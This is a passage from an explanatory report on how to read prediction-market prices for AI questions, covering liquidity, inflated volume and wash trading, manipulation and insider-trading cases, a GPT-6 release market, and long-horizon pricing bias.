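On Manifold with L = 1,000, moving a price from 20 to 40 percent costs 316 points, close to the 288 under the logarithmic rule. Moving it from 90 to 99 percent costs 6,950, against 2,303 under the logarithmic rule, so extreme prices are harder to reach on Manifold. Users can also add to a pool or leave standing orders, so two markets at the same percentage may differ a lot in depth.

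In April, Manifold's traders gave a 45 percent chance of an Epoch index record of 175 or more in 2026, while the illustrative trend model in the first section gave 11 percent. If this had been a separate yes/no market with L = 1,000, someone who trusted the trend model would have had to stake about 1,740 points of play money to bring the price down to 11 percent, for an expected gain of about 300 points. That is a small reward for closing a gap of 34 percentage points.

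An automated market maker seems to help when few people are trading. *Crowd Prediction Systems* reports a randomized comparison with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which markets with a logarithmic market maker were more accurate than markets with order books. This is probably because a lone informed trader can always trade with the market maker, whereas an order book may be empty.

### Why volume misleads

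Most market pages show volume prominently, but it can mean several things. *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (Slivkoff, 2025) describes a trade in which someone sold 10,000 Yes contracts for $90. One buyer took some of them for $28, and Polymarket matched the rest with a trader who was selling No and received $6,781. The volume is 10,000 if it means contracts, $90 if it means the first seller's cash, and about $6,810 if it means the other two traders' cash. Most dashboards added the two cash amounts and got about $6,900. Over months, this roughly doubles the total. Slivkoff's firm, Paradigm, invests in Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, but the accounting is easy to check, and Qin and Yang found a similar result. Their archive of Polymarket trades from November 2022 to April 2026 holds $60.9 billion of recorded volume, which drops to $28.6 billion without the duplicates.

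Some of the remaining trades are fake. In wash trading, two accounts that belong to the same person can pass 1,000 contracts back and forth at 50 cents, and after a hundred passes the market shows $50,000 of volume although nobody has taken any risk.

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for wash trading in Polymarket's full trading history up to October 2025. They scored each account by how consistently it closed its positions before the market resolved. They then repeatedly adjusted each account's score towards the scores of its trading partners until the scores stopped changing, because market makers also close positions early. An account kept a high score only if it traded mostly with other high-scoring accounts.

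By this method, nearly 25 percent of all volume looked like wash trading. The share peaked at nearly 60 percent in December 2024, fell below 5 percent by May 2025 and rose to about 20 percent in October. The share also varied by type of market, from 45 percent in sports to 17 percent in elections and 3 percent in crypto, so the overall figure is a poor estimate for any single AI question. Polymarket charged no fees at the time, and many users hoped that heavy trading would earn them free tokens later. One of the researchers told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information.

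Polymarket introduced fees between January and March 2026, which makes wash trading more expensive. Qin and Yang's measure of wash trading is close to zero in every category, but it detects only trades that form closed loops of up to five steps, and they haven't checked it against known cases. Sirolly and colleagues found that another loop-based method missed much of the activity that theirs detected. Qin and Yang also report the median market, which can have little wash trading even when a few large markets have a lot. The 25 percent estimate seems the better guide to the period it covers, though it has no confirmed cases to check against either.

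The number of traders is also a weak sign, because a small minority contributes most of the information in the price. According to The Jerusalem Post, Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that about 3 percent of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. Crane and Strumpf report that people with more than 100 trades made up 93 percent of the volume on Kalshi's 2024 election markets.

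Informed traders are also hard to spot by the size of their bets. Qin and Yang picked out the first unusually large trade of $100 or more in each market. Those trades were on the winning side 52.3 percent of the time, compared with 50.2 percent for all trades.

### Does liquidity buy accuracy?

Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) describes decades of hope that more bettors would make prices more accurate. There is now enough trading to test this, and the results are mixed.

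Crane and Strumpf compared daily prices for the 2024 US elections with the forecasts of poll-based statistical models, using trading data that Kalshi supplied. These are mean Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Contests | Traded on Kalshi | Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| Presidency, by state | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
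| Senate, 19 races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 | – |
| House, 24 districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 | – |

Kalshi beat both models in the state and Senate races, and nationally it also beat a third, Silver Bulletin, which scored 0.241. It lost in the House, where the district contracts opened six days before the election and drew only about $10,000 each. Kalshi was more accurate than FiveThirtyEight in only 4 of the 24 districts, and betting on FiveThirtyEight's side whenever its forecast differed from Kalshi's price would have made 58 cents per dollar staked, before fees.

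This fits the idea that more money in a market makes its prices more accurate, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Kalshi's national score is what a forecaster would get by giving Trump a 57 percent chance every day, and 0.252 is about what a constant 50 percent forecast would get. If Harris had won, the order would have reversed. The seven battleground states all went to Trump, so they are closer to one test than to seven. The Senate gap between Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight is tiny. Crane and Strumpf say that the House sample is too small to separate the effect of thin trading from a bad week.

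Clinton and Huang (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Prediction Markets?*, a study of more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the same campaign. On the eve of the election, 93 percent of the markets on PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, predicted the outcome better than chance. The figure was 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket, the largest of the three.

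These percentages in effect measure how often the outcome with the higher price happened. Unlike Brier scores, they count a correct call at 51 cents the same as one at 95 cents. A perfectly calibrated market at 67 cents would be right 67 percent of the time, so an exchange that lists many uncertain questions will look worse, however good its prices are.

Kalshi and especially Polymarket offered more niche bets than PredictIt, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether he would say a certain word in a speech (Good Authority, *The perils of election prediction markets*, 2025). After Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, though PredictIt stayed ahead. They also found that markets with more trading weren't more accurate. When Crane and Strumpf compared PredictIt and Kalshi on the same races and days, Kalshi was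 slightly better, scoring 0.182 against PredictIt's 0.193 in Georgia and Wisconsin, and 0.117 against 0.119 in two Senate races. Much of PredictIt's lead probably came from the questions it listed.

The best evidence that participation causes accuracy comes from tennis betting. Comparing large markets with small ones is unreliable, since traders may be drawn to a market because its prices are bad. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* (Brown and Yang, 2018) avoids this problem by studying the annual tournament at Queen's Club in London, which clashes with a major football tournament every other year. It uses more than 13 million second-by-second prices from the betting exchange Betfair, covering 271 matches from 2008 to 2013. In football years, trades were about 18 percent less frequent before matches and 15 percent less frequent during them, while the average trade was about the same size.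 Tennis prices were significantly less accurate in those years, even though the top players appeared about as often as in other years.

On exchanges with more varied questions, however, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that political prices are often too close to 50 percent, and that large political trades on Kalshi are associated with more of this error. The association is weaker and less reliable on Polymarket.

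Qin and Yang compared Brier scores with trading conditions in 1,019 Polymarket markets. They found no detectable link between the number of trades and accuracy, but markets with wider spreads had lower errors. They think the errors were lower because specialists dominate niche markets. Another possible explanation is that the markets with wide spreads had easier questions. The easiest questions have prices near 0 or 100, and the regression adjusts for price only with a straight line, which can't account for both ends being easy. The regression probably included no AI questions, because one of its variables has values only for crypto, politics and short-term price moves.

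Accuracy may improve with trading volume until a market is worth an informed trader's time and then mostly level off, which would reconcile these findings. Prices can be accurate without much trading if market makers update their quotes when news arrives. One of the researchers behind *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), a study of Polymarket, made this argument on Hacker News and said his team had seen no link between volume and accuracy past a certain threshold. The tennis result suggests that accuracy doesn't level off completely, at least when bettors have to react to every point.

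### From elections to AI questions

Most AI markets are small by election standards. Polymarket's science and technology category, which combines AI with weather, space and medicine, had 3,969 of the roughly one million yes/no markets that Qin and Yang compared. The Anthropic market averaged about $40,000 per outcome, more than Kalshi's House district markets but far less than Kalshi's market on control of the House. FiveThirtyEight beat Kalshi on both. Polymarket's page nonetheless cites the Anthropic market's $319,000 total as evidence of "a deep pool of market participants".

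The House result may not carry over to thin AI markets, because election models draw on decades of past elections, while the fastest-moving AI series are only a few years old. But a benchmark trend extends the same number that will settle the question, whereas a poll measures only indirectly how people will vote. For a benchmark score due in two months, the trend may therefore have a larger advantage over a thin market than FiveThirtyEight had. A release date usually has no series to extend, so even a poor price may be the best forecast available.

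An AI market with $30,000 of volume could be excellent if it has one well-informed trader. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, a researcher who worked on the study of 1.72 million accounts reports that, a day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets called 78 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 62 percent for Wall Street analysts. The analysts may have made their estimates earlier, but the result suggests that markets can do well on company news that few people follow closely. Outsiders can't see who is trading, so they must rely on indirect signs, such as a narrow spread, quotes that return soon after a large trade, and price changes that last.

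If two exchanges list the same question, it also helps to know which price usually moves first. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites research in which Polymarket's prices moved before Kalshi's in politics and entertainment, while Kalshi's moved first in sports and when its share of trading was higher. For an AI question, the busier exchange is probably the better guess for which price moves first.

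Liquidity also changes over a market's life. Nechepurenko cites evidence that the effect of an order of a given size on Polymarket's 2024 presidential price fell more than tenfold over the market's ten months. Anyone quoting an old price needs the spread and depth from the day of that price.

As a rough rule, a contract with about $10,000 of trading and a spread above five cents deserves no more weight than one informed person's opinion, and a good trend model, if there is one, should take precedence over it. Above about $10 million of trading, Kalshi's prices did at least as well as the poll-based models, though this evidence comes from only one election. Crane and Strumpf's comparisons don't cover trading volumes between $424,000 and $10 million, where a popular AI market could easily fall.

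## Checking for manipulation and insider trading

A market with clear rules and decent depth can still give a misleading price if somebody has a motive to distort it. *Price manipulation* means trading to change the price that readers see. *Settlement manipulation* means holding contracts and interfering with the source that decides the outcome, such as a leaderboard. *Insider trading* means betting on confidential knowledge.

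Price manipulation makes the price wrong. Settlement manipulation can leave the price right about who will get paid but wrong about whether the event will happen, much like a high false-Yes rate. Insider trading usually makes the price more accurate, at least for a while.

### Pushing a price to influence readers

Market prices reach many people who never trade. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that Dow Jones announced in January 2026 that it would show Polymarket odds in its publications, including the Wall Street Journal. A company raising money might want readers to see a 70 percent chance that its next model arrives by summer.

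The best-known argument against worrying about manipulation dates from 2009, when the economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. Suppose an event is 40 percent likely and the price is 40 cents, in a market that uses Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule with the liquidity parameter b set to 1,000. A manipulator spends about $405 to push the price to 60 cents and gets 811 contracts. They are worth $324 on average, so she expects to lose $81. Whoever pushes the price back to 40 cents expects to gain the same $81.

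The manipulator is therefore paying other traders to find the right price. If nobody distorted this market, an afternoon of research might not be worth anyone's time. Traders who expect distortions have a reason to do the research, and they'll also correct any honest mistakes they find.

This works only if some traders can work out that 40 percent is right, have the money to trade on it, and recognise that the buyer is manipulating the price. If they think the buyer knows something they don't, they may raise their own estimates instead.

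Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 yes/no markets, many of them about AI, to three groups. In the first group they bet on Yes until the price rose by 5 points, in the second they bet on No until it fell by 5, and in the third they did nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

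The gap between the Yes and No groups started at 10 points:

| Time since the bets | Gap between groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Two months after a 5-point push, the average market's price was still nearly 3 points off. Older studies had mostly found that manipulated prices recovered quickly.

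Some markets recovered more than others. Traders undid 47 percent of the push within a week when Metaculus had the same question, compared with 23 percent when it didn't, although that difference is only weakly significant. They undid 33 percent in markets with an above-average number of traders and 17 percent in the others. This fits Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation that people partly learn from the price itself. In their simulations, a push never faded if traders relied only on the price.

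The experiment covers only thin markets, because it excluded any that would have cost more than 200 points of play money (about $2 in charity donations at the time) to move. A later test on 110 Manifold markets used bets of about $16 each, in a currency that users could convert into dollars. There too, the resulting price changes faded but did not disappear in the first week.

A remaining 3-point shift in the price hardly matters to someone deciding between 40 and 70 percent. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that a real manipulator could do more damage by betting repeatedly and in varying amounts. They also suspect that a very large push would fade faster because other traders wouldn't find it credible.

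*Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, a January 2026 study by Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), looks at one very rich trader instead. They simulated an election market with 100 well-informed bettors and one "whale" whose view of the odds was 10 points too high and never changed. The whale needed about 40 percent of all the money in the market to distort the price meaningfully. They also derived a simple formula for where the price settles:

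price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error

If bettors holding 40 percent of the money are off by 10 points, the price is off by 4 points. A whale with the same share who is off by 50 points would cause a 20-point error. The distortion lasted longer when the other bettors were slow to learn or copied the market price strongly. Well-informed bettors profited from it, as Hanson and Oprea would expect.

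Forty percent of the money is an enormous sum in a presidential market but not in a typical AI market. At one point, Struct listed just 202 traders and $3,316 of liquidity for Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by September 30, 2026. A trader with a few thousand dollars could have dominated it.

Overall, the evidence supports Hanson and Oprea when traders can check the right answer elsewhere. It gives much less reason to trust a small market on a question that nobody else is forecasting.

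### Distorting what settles the contract

The best evidence on settlement manipulation comes from bitcoin contracts. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that paid a dollar if the price of bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. The contract settled on a single reading at each of those times, from a feed that combined prices from many exchanges. Someone who held it could therefore win by buying enough bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level.

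*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu 2026, first posted on June 30) checked whether people did this by comparing trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, before and after the launch. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 percent. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was close to 50 cents, when a small push could decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the last-second price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news would have lasted.

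Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of windows (about 1,600) with the most unusual last-second trading. In these windows, sides priced at 90 to 100 percent just before the close lost 34 percent of the time when the last-second trading went against them, compared with 1 percent in normal windows. The researchers identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. Those accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows, and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

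The 34 percent figure doesn't prove intent, because a large last-second trade can overturn a result whatever its motive. Some of the 821 accounts may just have been lucky, since Dai and colleagues chose them partly because they had made money. Hedging is another possible motive, but traders who hedge would normally build up their bitcoin positions over the five minutes. The stronger evidence is the price reversals and the comparison with Polymarket's 15-minute contract, where last-second trading rose by only about 7 percent. Both are harder to explain innocently.

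Polymarket announced a new settlement rule on July 30, two weeks after Bloomberg reported the study. From August 7 the contract settled on an average price, and from August 14 that average covered the final 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by a sixth as much. The unusual trading largely disappeared. A group of 921 accounts made $7.4 million in the suspicious windows over the 79 days before the change and $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. Part of that drop would have happened anyway, because lucky accounts don't stay lucky, but that doesn't explain why the last-second trading on Binance also stopped.

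### Which AI contracts are open to this

Traders can't change who wins an election by buying contracts. With AI questions, a few people often have some control over the outcome. Interfering pays when:

number of contracts held × increase in the chance of winning > cost of interfering

Suppose an engineer holds 20,000 contracts on her company having the top-ranked model at noon on December 31. Her team could submit a version tuned to what voters like, which would raise the chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. Her contracts would then be worth $6,000 more on average, which is trivial for the company but tempting for her. She would also have to be able to buy 20,000 contracts without pushing up the price, and most AI contracts don't trade heavily enough for that.

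| What settles the contract | Who could influence it | A cheap way to do it | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard rank at a set minute | The developer, or an organised group of voters | Submit a version tuned to voters just before the check | Shifting a rank takes many votes |
| Release by a deadline | The developer's managers | Open a public waiting list, if the rules count it | A bad launch costs far more than the bet pays |
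| Score on an index of many benchmarks | The developer | Hurry or delay a release | A weak model can't fake dozens of tests |
| A company's own safety rating | The company | Rename or drop the category | Very little |

The bitcoin case suggests looking at the length of the period a contract measures. A ranking at a single minute is easier to distort than an average over a month. A Kalshi contract that pays if a company leads on *any* day before a deadline is probably the easiest to distort, because one day in the lead is enough. The distance from the threshold matters too. Manipulation can do little to overcome a rival's 40-point lead, but a small push could decide a tie for first place on December 30, as it could a bitcoin window trading at 50 cents.

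Without the five-minute contract, nobody had a reason to push the bitcoin price at those exact seconds, but AI developers want to top leaderboards for publicity whether or not anyone is betting on them. Traders know this, so a leaderboard contract may be priced quite accurately even if developers are gaming the leaderboard. The gaming is still a problem for a reader who treats the contract as a forecast of which model is best.

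American law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and Dai and colleagues note that the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reaffirmed this for event contracts in 2026. A contract on a date that one company picks doesn't fit that standard well. In practice, the main protection is that most of these markets are too small to be worth manipulating.

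### Trading on inside knowledge

WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets (Slashdot, *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the person had used confidential information on outside markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI didn't reveal the employee's name or the trades, and said its policies forbid using such information for personal gain.

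It may not have been an isolated case. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023, based on each account's age, trading history and amount staked. These flags don't establish insider trading, because some newcomers who bet heavily on an OpenAI launch will have been lucky, and the count leaves out similar accounts that lost.

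In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer who allegedly used an internal tool to see the company's list of the most-searched people of 2025 before it was published, and made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (CBS News, *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*, 2026). According to ABC57's *Federal prosecutors charge Google engineer for allegedly using insider info*, he put $381.12 on the singer d4vd making the list when the price implied a near-zero chance. The bets were about celebrities, not AI, but they show how insiders can profit from unlikely outcomes. He was the second person charged over prediction-market insider trading that year, after a US soldier who allegedly bet on the capture of Venezuela's president.

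Polymarket and Kalshi have changed how they talk about insider trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that both had courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets are a "signal". By June 2026, ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) was describing a race to curb insider trading. Stephanie (2026), in *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, reports that Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, now argues that open trading records help to expose it. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reports that in October Kalshi was examining a handful of small long-shot bets that had correctly picked the next White House press secretary.

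American commodities law bans trading on information obtained or used in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty of confidentiality. It doesn't ban all trading on private knowledge, so a farmer can trade on what he knows about his own harvest. Fortune (2026) quotes the US attorney Jay Clayton as saying, after the Google charges, that corporate insiders can't use confidential business information to profit "in our markets". LeoDex's *Google Engineer Charged with Insider Trading on Polymarket* reports that the CFTC filed a parallel civil complaint seeking repayment, penalties and a trading ban, and that Congress opened an investigation into Polymarket and Kalshi. In October 2026, federal regulators and the states were still clashing over prediction markets.

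### Why an insider helps the price and hurts the market

Insiders who sell after hearing that a launch has slipped make the price more accurate, and that is the argument for tolerating them.

Insider trading costs the people who trade with insiders money. Suppose a market maker thinks an event is 50 percent likely, and one order in ten comes from someone who already knows the outcome. The other orders are equally likely to be buys or sells. If the event is going to happen, 55 orders in every 100 will be to buy Yes, and if it isn't, 45 will. A buy order therefore raises the probability to 55 percent, so the market maker has to charge 55 cents to break even. Similarly, she can pay a seller only 45 cents. With one insider in fifty orders, she would need a spread of only 2 cents instead of 10.

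With a 10-cent spread around 50 cents, someone whose research puts the chance at 53 percent can't profit from trading, so the price never reflects that research. This matters most for questions that no single insider can answer. Nobody at OpenAI knows what Google will release in December, so the price of a contract on the year-end leader depends on outsiders who combine evidence about each company. If insiders at those companies drive the outsiders away, the price could become less accurate.

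Insiders may also trade too late to be useful. The United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026. A week earlier, Polymarket's contract for a strike by that date cost 20 cents. Fan and colleagues cite reports that six new accounts made about $1.2 million in the hours before the strike. They also found that, for 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that occurred, prices a day before the first public report were on the right side of 50 percent only 56 percent of the time. For 51 scheduled central-bank decisions, the figure was 100 percent.

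Only about one eighth of the information in the prices they studied was about when an event would happen, and the rest was about whether it would happen. Product launches may differ, since more people usually know about them for longer. Still, a reader who wants a month's warning of a release shouldn't count on insiders to provide it.

### The GPT-6 Astra release market

Polymarket's contract on GPT-6 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell manipulation from insider trading. It paid out if OpenAI made the model available to the general public by September 30, 2026, including through a public waiting list but not a closed beta.

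On April 25 the GPT-6 contract cost 57 cents, 14.5 points less than the day before. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* (2026) shows that traders had exchanged just $141 in that time. Someone at OpenAI may have known of a delay, but one impatient seller would have had the same effect, so a sensible reader would have ignored the move.

In July the price was about 78 percent. On August 7 OpenAI said it had slowed the release because it couldn't rule out that the model, code-named Astra, had critical hacking abilities. Another Orrery page, *GPT-6 released by…?*, shows the September contract at 43 cents after a 13.5-point fall in one day. That snapshot probably dates from the following week, because the August 7 contract had stopped trading while the August 14 contract was still open. By August 19 the price had recovered to about 72 percent, according to 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？*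 (2026).

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get access "in the coming days". The first day's access probably wouldn't have satisfied the rules, but the wider rollout, which Founderz's *ChatGPT-6 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes, almost certainly did, weeks before the deadline.

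If the contract resolved Yes, the Brier scores are 0.048 for the July price, 0.078 for the mid-August price, 0.185 for the April price of 57 percent, and 0.325 for the 43 percent price. The July price scores best partly by luck, because it came before the safety delay was announced. Lowering the estimate after such an announcement was reasonable.

The July price also gives a hint about insider trading. If people who knew about a coming delay had been selling heavily, the price would have dropped before August 7. Either insiders weren't trading much, or OpenAI hadn't yet decided on a delay.

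In mid-August, Polymarket traders put 59 percent on a release by September 15. If the chance was the same each day, that implies about 14 percent for the week from August 31 to September 6. Traders on Myriad, another exchange, put about 39 percent on that week, and the launch did fall in it. The two prices are compatible, because that week falls before September 15 and 39 percent is less than 59. Polymarket's traders may also have expected a launch in early September. But someone who read only the September 30 contract would have missed a useful forecast of the date.

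### Signs a reader can check

When a price jumps without obvious news, it helps to compare the time of the jump with company announcements and news reports, and to check how much money changed hands. A 15-point move on $141 of trading is almost no evidence. If the trade was larger, the next question is whether anyone could have inside knowledge. For a release next month, an unexplained jump may be the first public sign of a real decision, so it deserves some weight even if the buyer was breaking the law. Nobody has inside knowledge about AGI in 2035, so for that question it's safer to keep using the average price from the weeks before the jump.

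**One dominant holder.** Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so anyone can see how much the largest accounts hold, although one person can use several accounts. The whale formula from Smart and colleagues gives a rough correction. If the holder has a share s of the money in the market, then:

others' view = (price − s × holder's view) / (1 − s)

Suppose the price is 70 percent and one account with 40 percent of the money seems to believe 90. The other traders' combined view is then about 57 percent. If you don't know what the account holder thinks, assuming they are certain gives a lower bound of 50 percent. The holder may be right, so the correction only shows how much of the forecast depends on one person.

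A gap of ten points or more between the price in a small market and the price on other exchanges is a reason to suspect manipulation, once you have ruled out differences in rules and deadlines. The Manifold experiment suggests that an outside forecast also helps traders correct a manipulated price, so a question that appears on Metaculus and two exchanges is safer than one that appears in only one place. If the only other number comes from a trend model, a disagreement could mean manipulation, but more often it means that traders expect the trend to change.

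**New accounts with concentrated bets.** An account that opened last week and has staked everything on one unlikely AI launch is worth noticing, even if the stakes are small, and particularly if several similar accounts appear within hours of each other. Unlike an attempt to push the price, this pattern suggests the price is still too low, because insiders trying to hide will buy less than they'd like to.

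## Correcting for long horizons

Suppose informed traders agree that an AI event has a 5 percent chance of happening within five years, and a contract on it trades at 15 cents. If the contract settled tomorrow, they would buy No at 85 cents until Yes fell to 5 cents. But because they would have to wait five years, they can earn more in a savings account, so they don't trade and the price stays at 15 cents.

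### The time-value band

If money earns 4 percent a year elsewhere, a dollar grows to 1.04⁵, or about $1.217, in five years. A Yes contract on this event returns 5 cents on average, so a buyer should pay at most 0.05 / 1.217, or 4.1 cents. A No contract returns 95 cents on average and is worth 78.1 cents today, so buying No is worthwhile only if Yes trades above 21.9 cents. Any price between 4.1 and 21.9 cents can persist, because nobody who knows the true chance gains by trading in that range.

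If β is what a dollar elsewhere grows to by settlement and q is the true chance, the limits are:

lowest price = q / β

highest price = 1 − (1 − q) / β

The width of this band is 1 − 1/β, and the event's probability affects only its position. At 4 percent a year, the width is 3.8 cents for a one-year contract, 7.5 for two years, 17.8 for five and 32.4 for ten. Five years out, the band runs from 41 to 59 cents for a 50 percent event and from 78 to 96 cents for a 95 percent event. The second band is almost entirely below the true chance.

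Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out the same band from the reader's side. At price p, traders stay out if their estimate lies between these limits:

1 − (1 − p)β < estimate < pβ

At 80 cents with five years to run, buying is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the event is more than 97 percent likely, and selling only for someone who thinks it is less than 76 percent likely. Someone who thinks it is 95 percent likely won't buy, but someone who thinks it is 75 percent likely will sell. Losing more buyers than sellers pulls the price down. Below 50 cents the opposite happens, so prices of long-dated contracts drift towards 50 cents. At 15 cents over the same period, the lower limit is below zero and the upper one is 18 percent, so the price could stay there even if informed traders consider the event impossible.

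These figures assume that traders hold until settlement and don't mind risk. They also depend on what traders could earn elsewhere. In the original example, someone who expects 10 percent a year from shares would not trade at any price from 3 to 41 cents. The most patient traders therefore set the limits, provided they have enough money.

### Interest, loans and early exit

Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, proposed that exchanges invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio so that waiting costs traders less. Exchanges have since adopted a simpler version, paying interest on open positions.

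Kalshi pays 3.50 percent a year on cash and positions, valuing positions each day at the last traded price. Only American users with an average monthly balance of at least $250 qualify. The rate can change at any time, and it was 4.05 percent when the programme began, according to Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. In the five-year example, the band shrinks to between 4.9 and 7.7 cents if the price doesn't change and the trader leaves the interest in the account.

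Polymarket pays a 4.00 percent "holding reward" only on certain markets. The 13 eligible events it listed in March 2026 were all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. The full band therefore applies to any AI contract on Polymarket that earns no reward.

Manifold offers loans instead of paying interest. Each day, users can claim free loans worth 1 to 3 percent of their positions. In any one market, the limit is 5 percent of their equity, which is the value of their positions minus what they owe. Total loans can't exceed equity for users without a higher subscription, so a user with positions worth 1,000 points can owe at most 500. If traders got half their stake back immediately, the band would run from 4.5 to 14.3 cents.

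| Terms for a 5 percent event settling in five years | Prices that can persist |
|---|---|
| No interest | 4.1–21.9 cents |
| Half the stake lent back at no interest | 4.5–14.3 cents |
| 3.50 percent interest on positions | 4.9–7.7 cents |
| 4.00 percent interest on positions | 5.0 cents |

Prices can also stay different on two exchanges with identical rules if their terms differ, because traders may not think a sure profit from buying both sides is worth a five-year wait.

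The Manifold row is optimistic, because traders compare a long bet with other Manifold bets, which may pay much better than 4 percent. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), one user reported raising their minimum edge for betting from 1.8 to 4 percent when free loans became unavailable. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that loans can only reduce the cost of waiting, whereas interest can make a fair long bet worth taking. Manifold briefly paid 5 percent interest in January 2026 but stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it.

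Traders can also sell before settlement. Someone who buys No at 85 cents needs the price to reach 88.4 cents within a year to earn 4 percent, so Yes would have to fall from 15 to 11.6 cents. Selling early therefore helps only if other traders will correct the price soon.

It can also make the problem worse. *A tool to find your underperforming Manifold positions and free up capital* (2026) recommends that traders who need funds sell any position whose best possible return is below the cost of a paid loan, about 10.9 percent a year. A No share bought today at 90 points in a market with three years left can earn at most 3.6 percent a year. Traders who follow the advice will sell it, which raises the price of Yes.

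### How large the distortion is

Page and Clemen tested their model on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets and found that prices were reasonably accurate near settlement but significantly biased further out. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, puts this bias at 4.7 to 10.9 points for contracts priced at 20 and 80 cents with more than 100 days left. Time value alone seems too small to explain it, since even a full year at 4 percent gives a band only 3.8 cents wide. Traders may have wanted much more than 4 percent for waiting, or something else may also have pushed prices towards 50 cents.

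Maresca found a much smaller effect in his own experiment. He ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2 as traders. The event's true probability was always 5 or 95 percent, and each trader got $10,000 and a private sample of 200 random draws that gave a good estimate of it. The event settled in either four days or two years, and the traders could put spare cash into a safe asset or a risky one.

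Without interest, the two-year wait raised the pricing error by 0.72 points, whereas an extended version of Antweiler's model predicted 6 points. The share of wealth in the market fell from 74.9 to 16.9 percent. Paying interest raised that share to 61.6 percent and removed about 83 percent of the extra error.

The recovery in participation seems more likely to carry over to real markets than the size of the error. All ten traders had good information, so they had little reason to set a bad price, and the time-value band only lets a bad price last. They also had only one market, whereas people choose among thousands. Maresca left out cautious traders because they hardly took part in his pilot runs.

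### Unlikely outcomes and differences between subjects

Contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much even when the wait is short. In a study by Bürgi and colleagues, Kalshi buyers lost over 60 percent of their money on contracts under 10 cents bought within ten days of closing. At that rate of loss, roughly two in every hundred 5-cent contracts pay out. Interest at 4 percent a year comes to about a tenth of a cent per dollar over ten days, which is too little to explain the loss. The researchers could reproduce the losses by assuming modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities. Buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit, and there is some evidence that the bias is shrinking.

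For a contract that won't resolve for years, this habit adds to the time-value effect. A price of a few cents on an AI catastrophe in 2031 is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on its probability.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measures how the error varies by subject and time left, using 64.7 million Kalshi trades from 2021 to 2025 and a larger set from Polymarket. For each group of trades it estimates a slope, b, that converts prices into frequencies. If the group has no general lean towards Yes or No, the conversion is:

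probability = p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

A slope of 1 means that prices match frequencies. Above 1 they are too close to 50 percent, and below 1 they are too extreme. The last two columns apply the formula to prices of 70 and 10 cents at least a month before closing:

| Subject on Kalshi | Slope, 1–2 days left | Slope, a month or more left | 70 cents means | 10 cents means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.73 | 81% | 2% |
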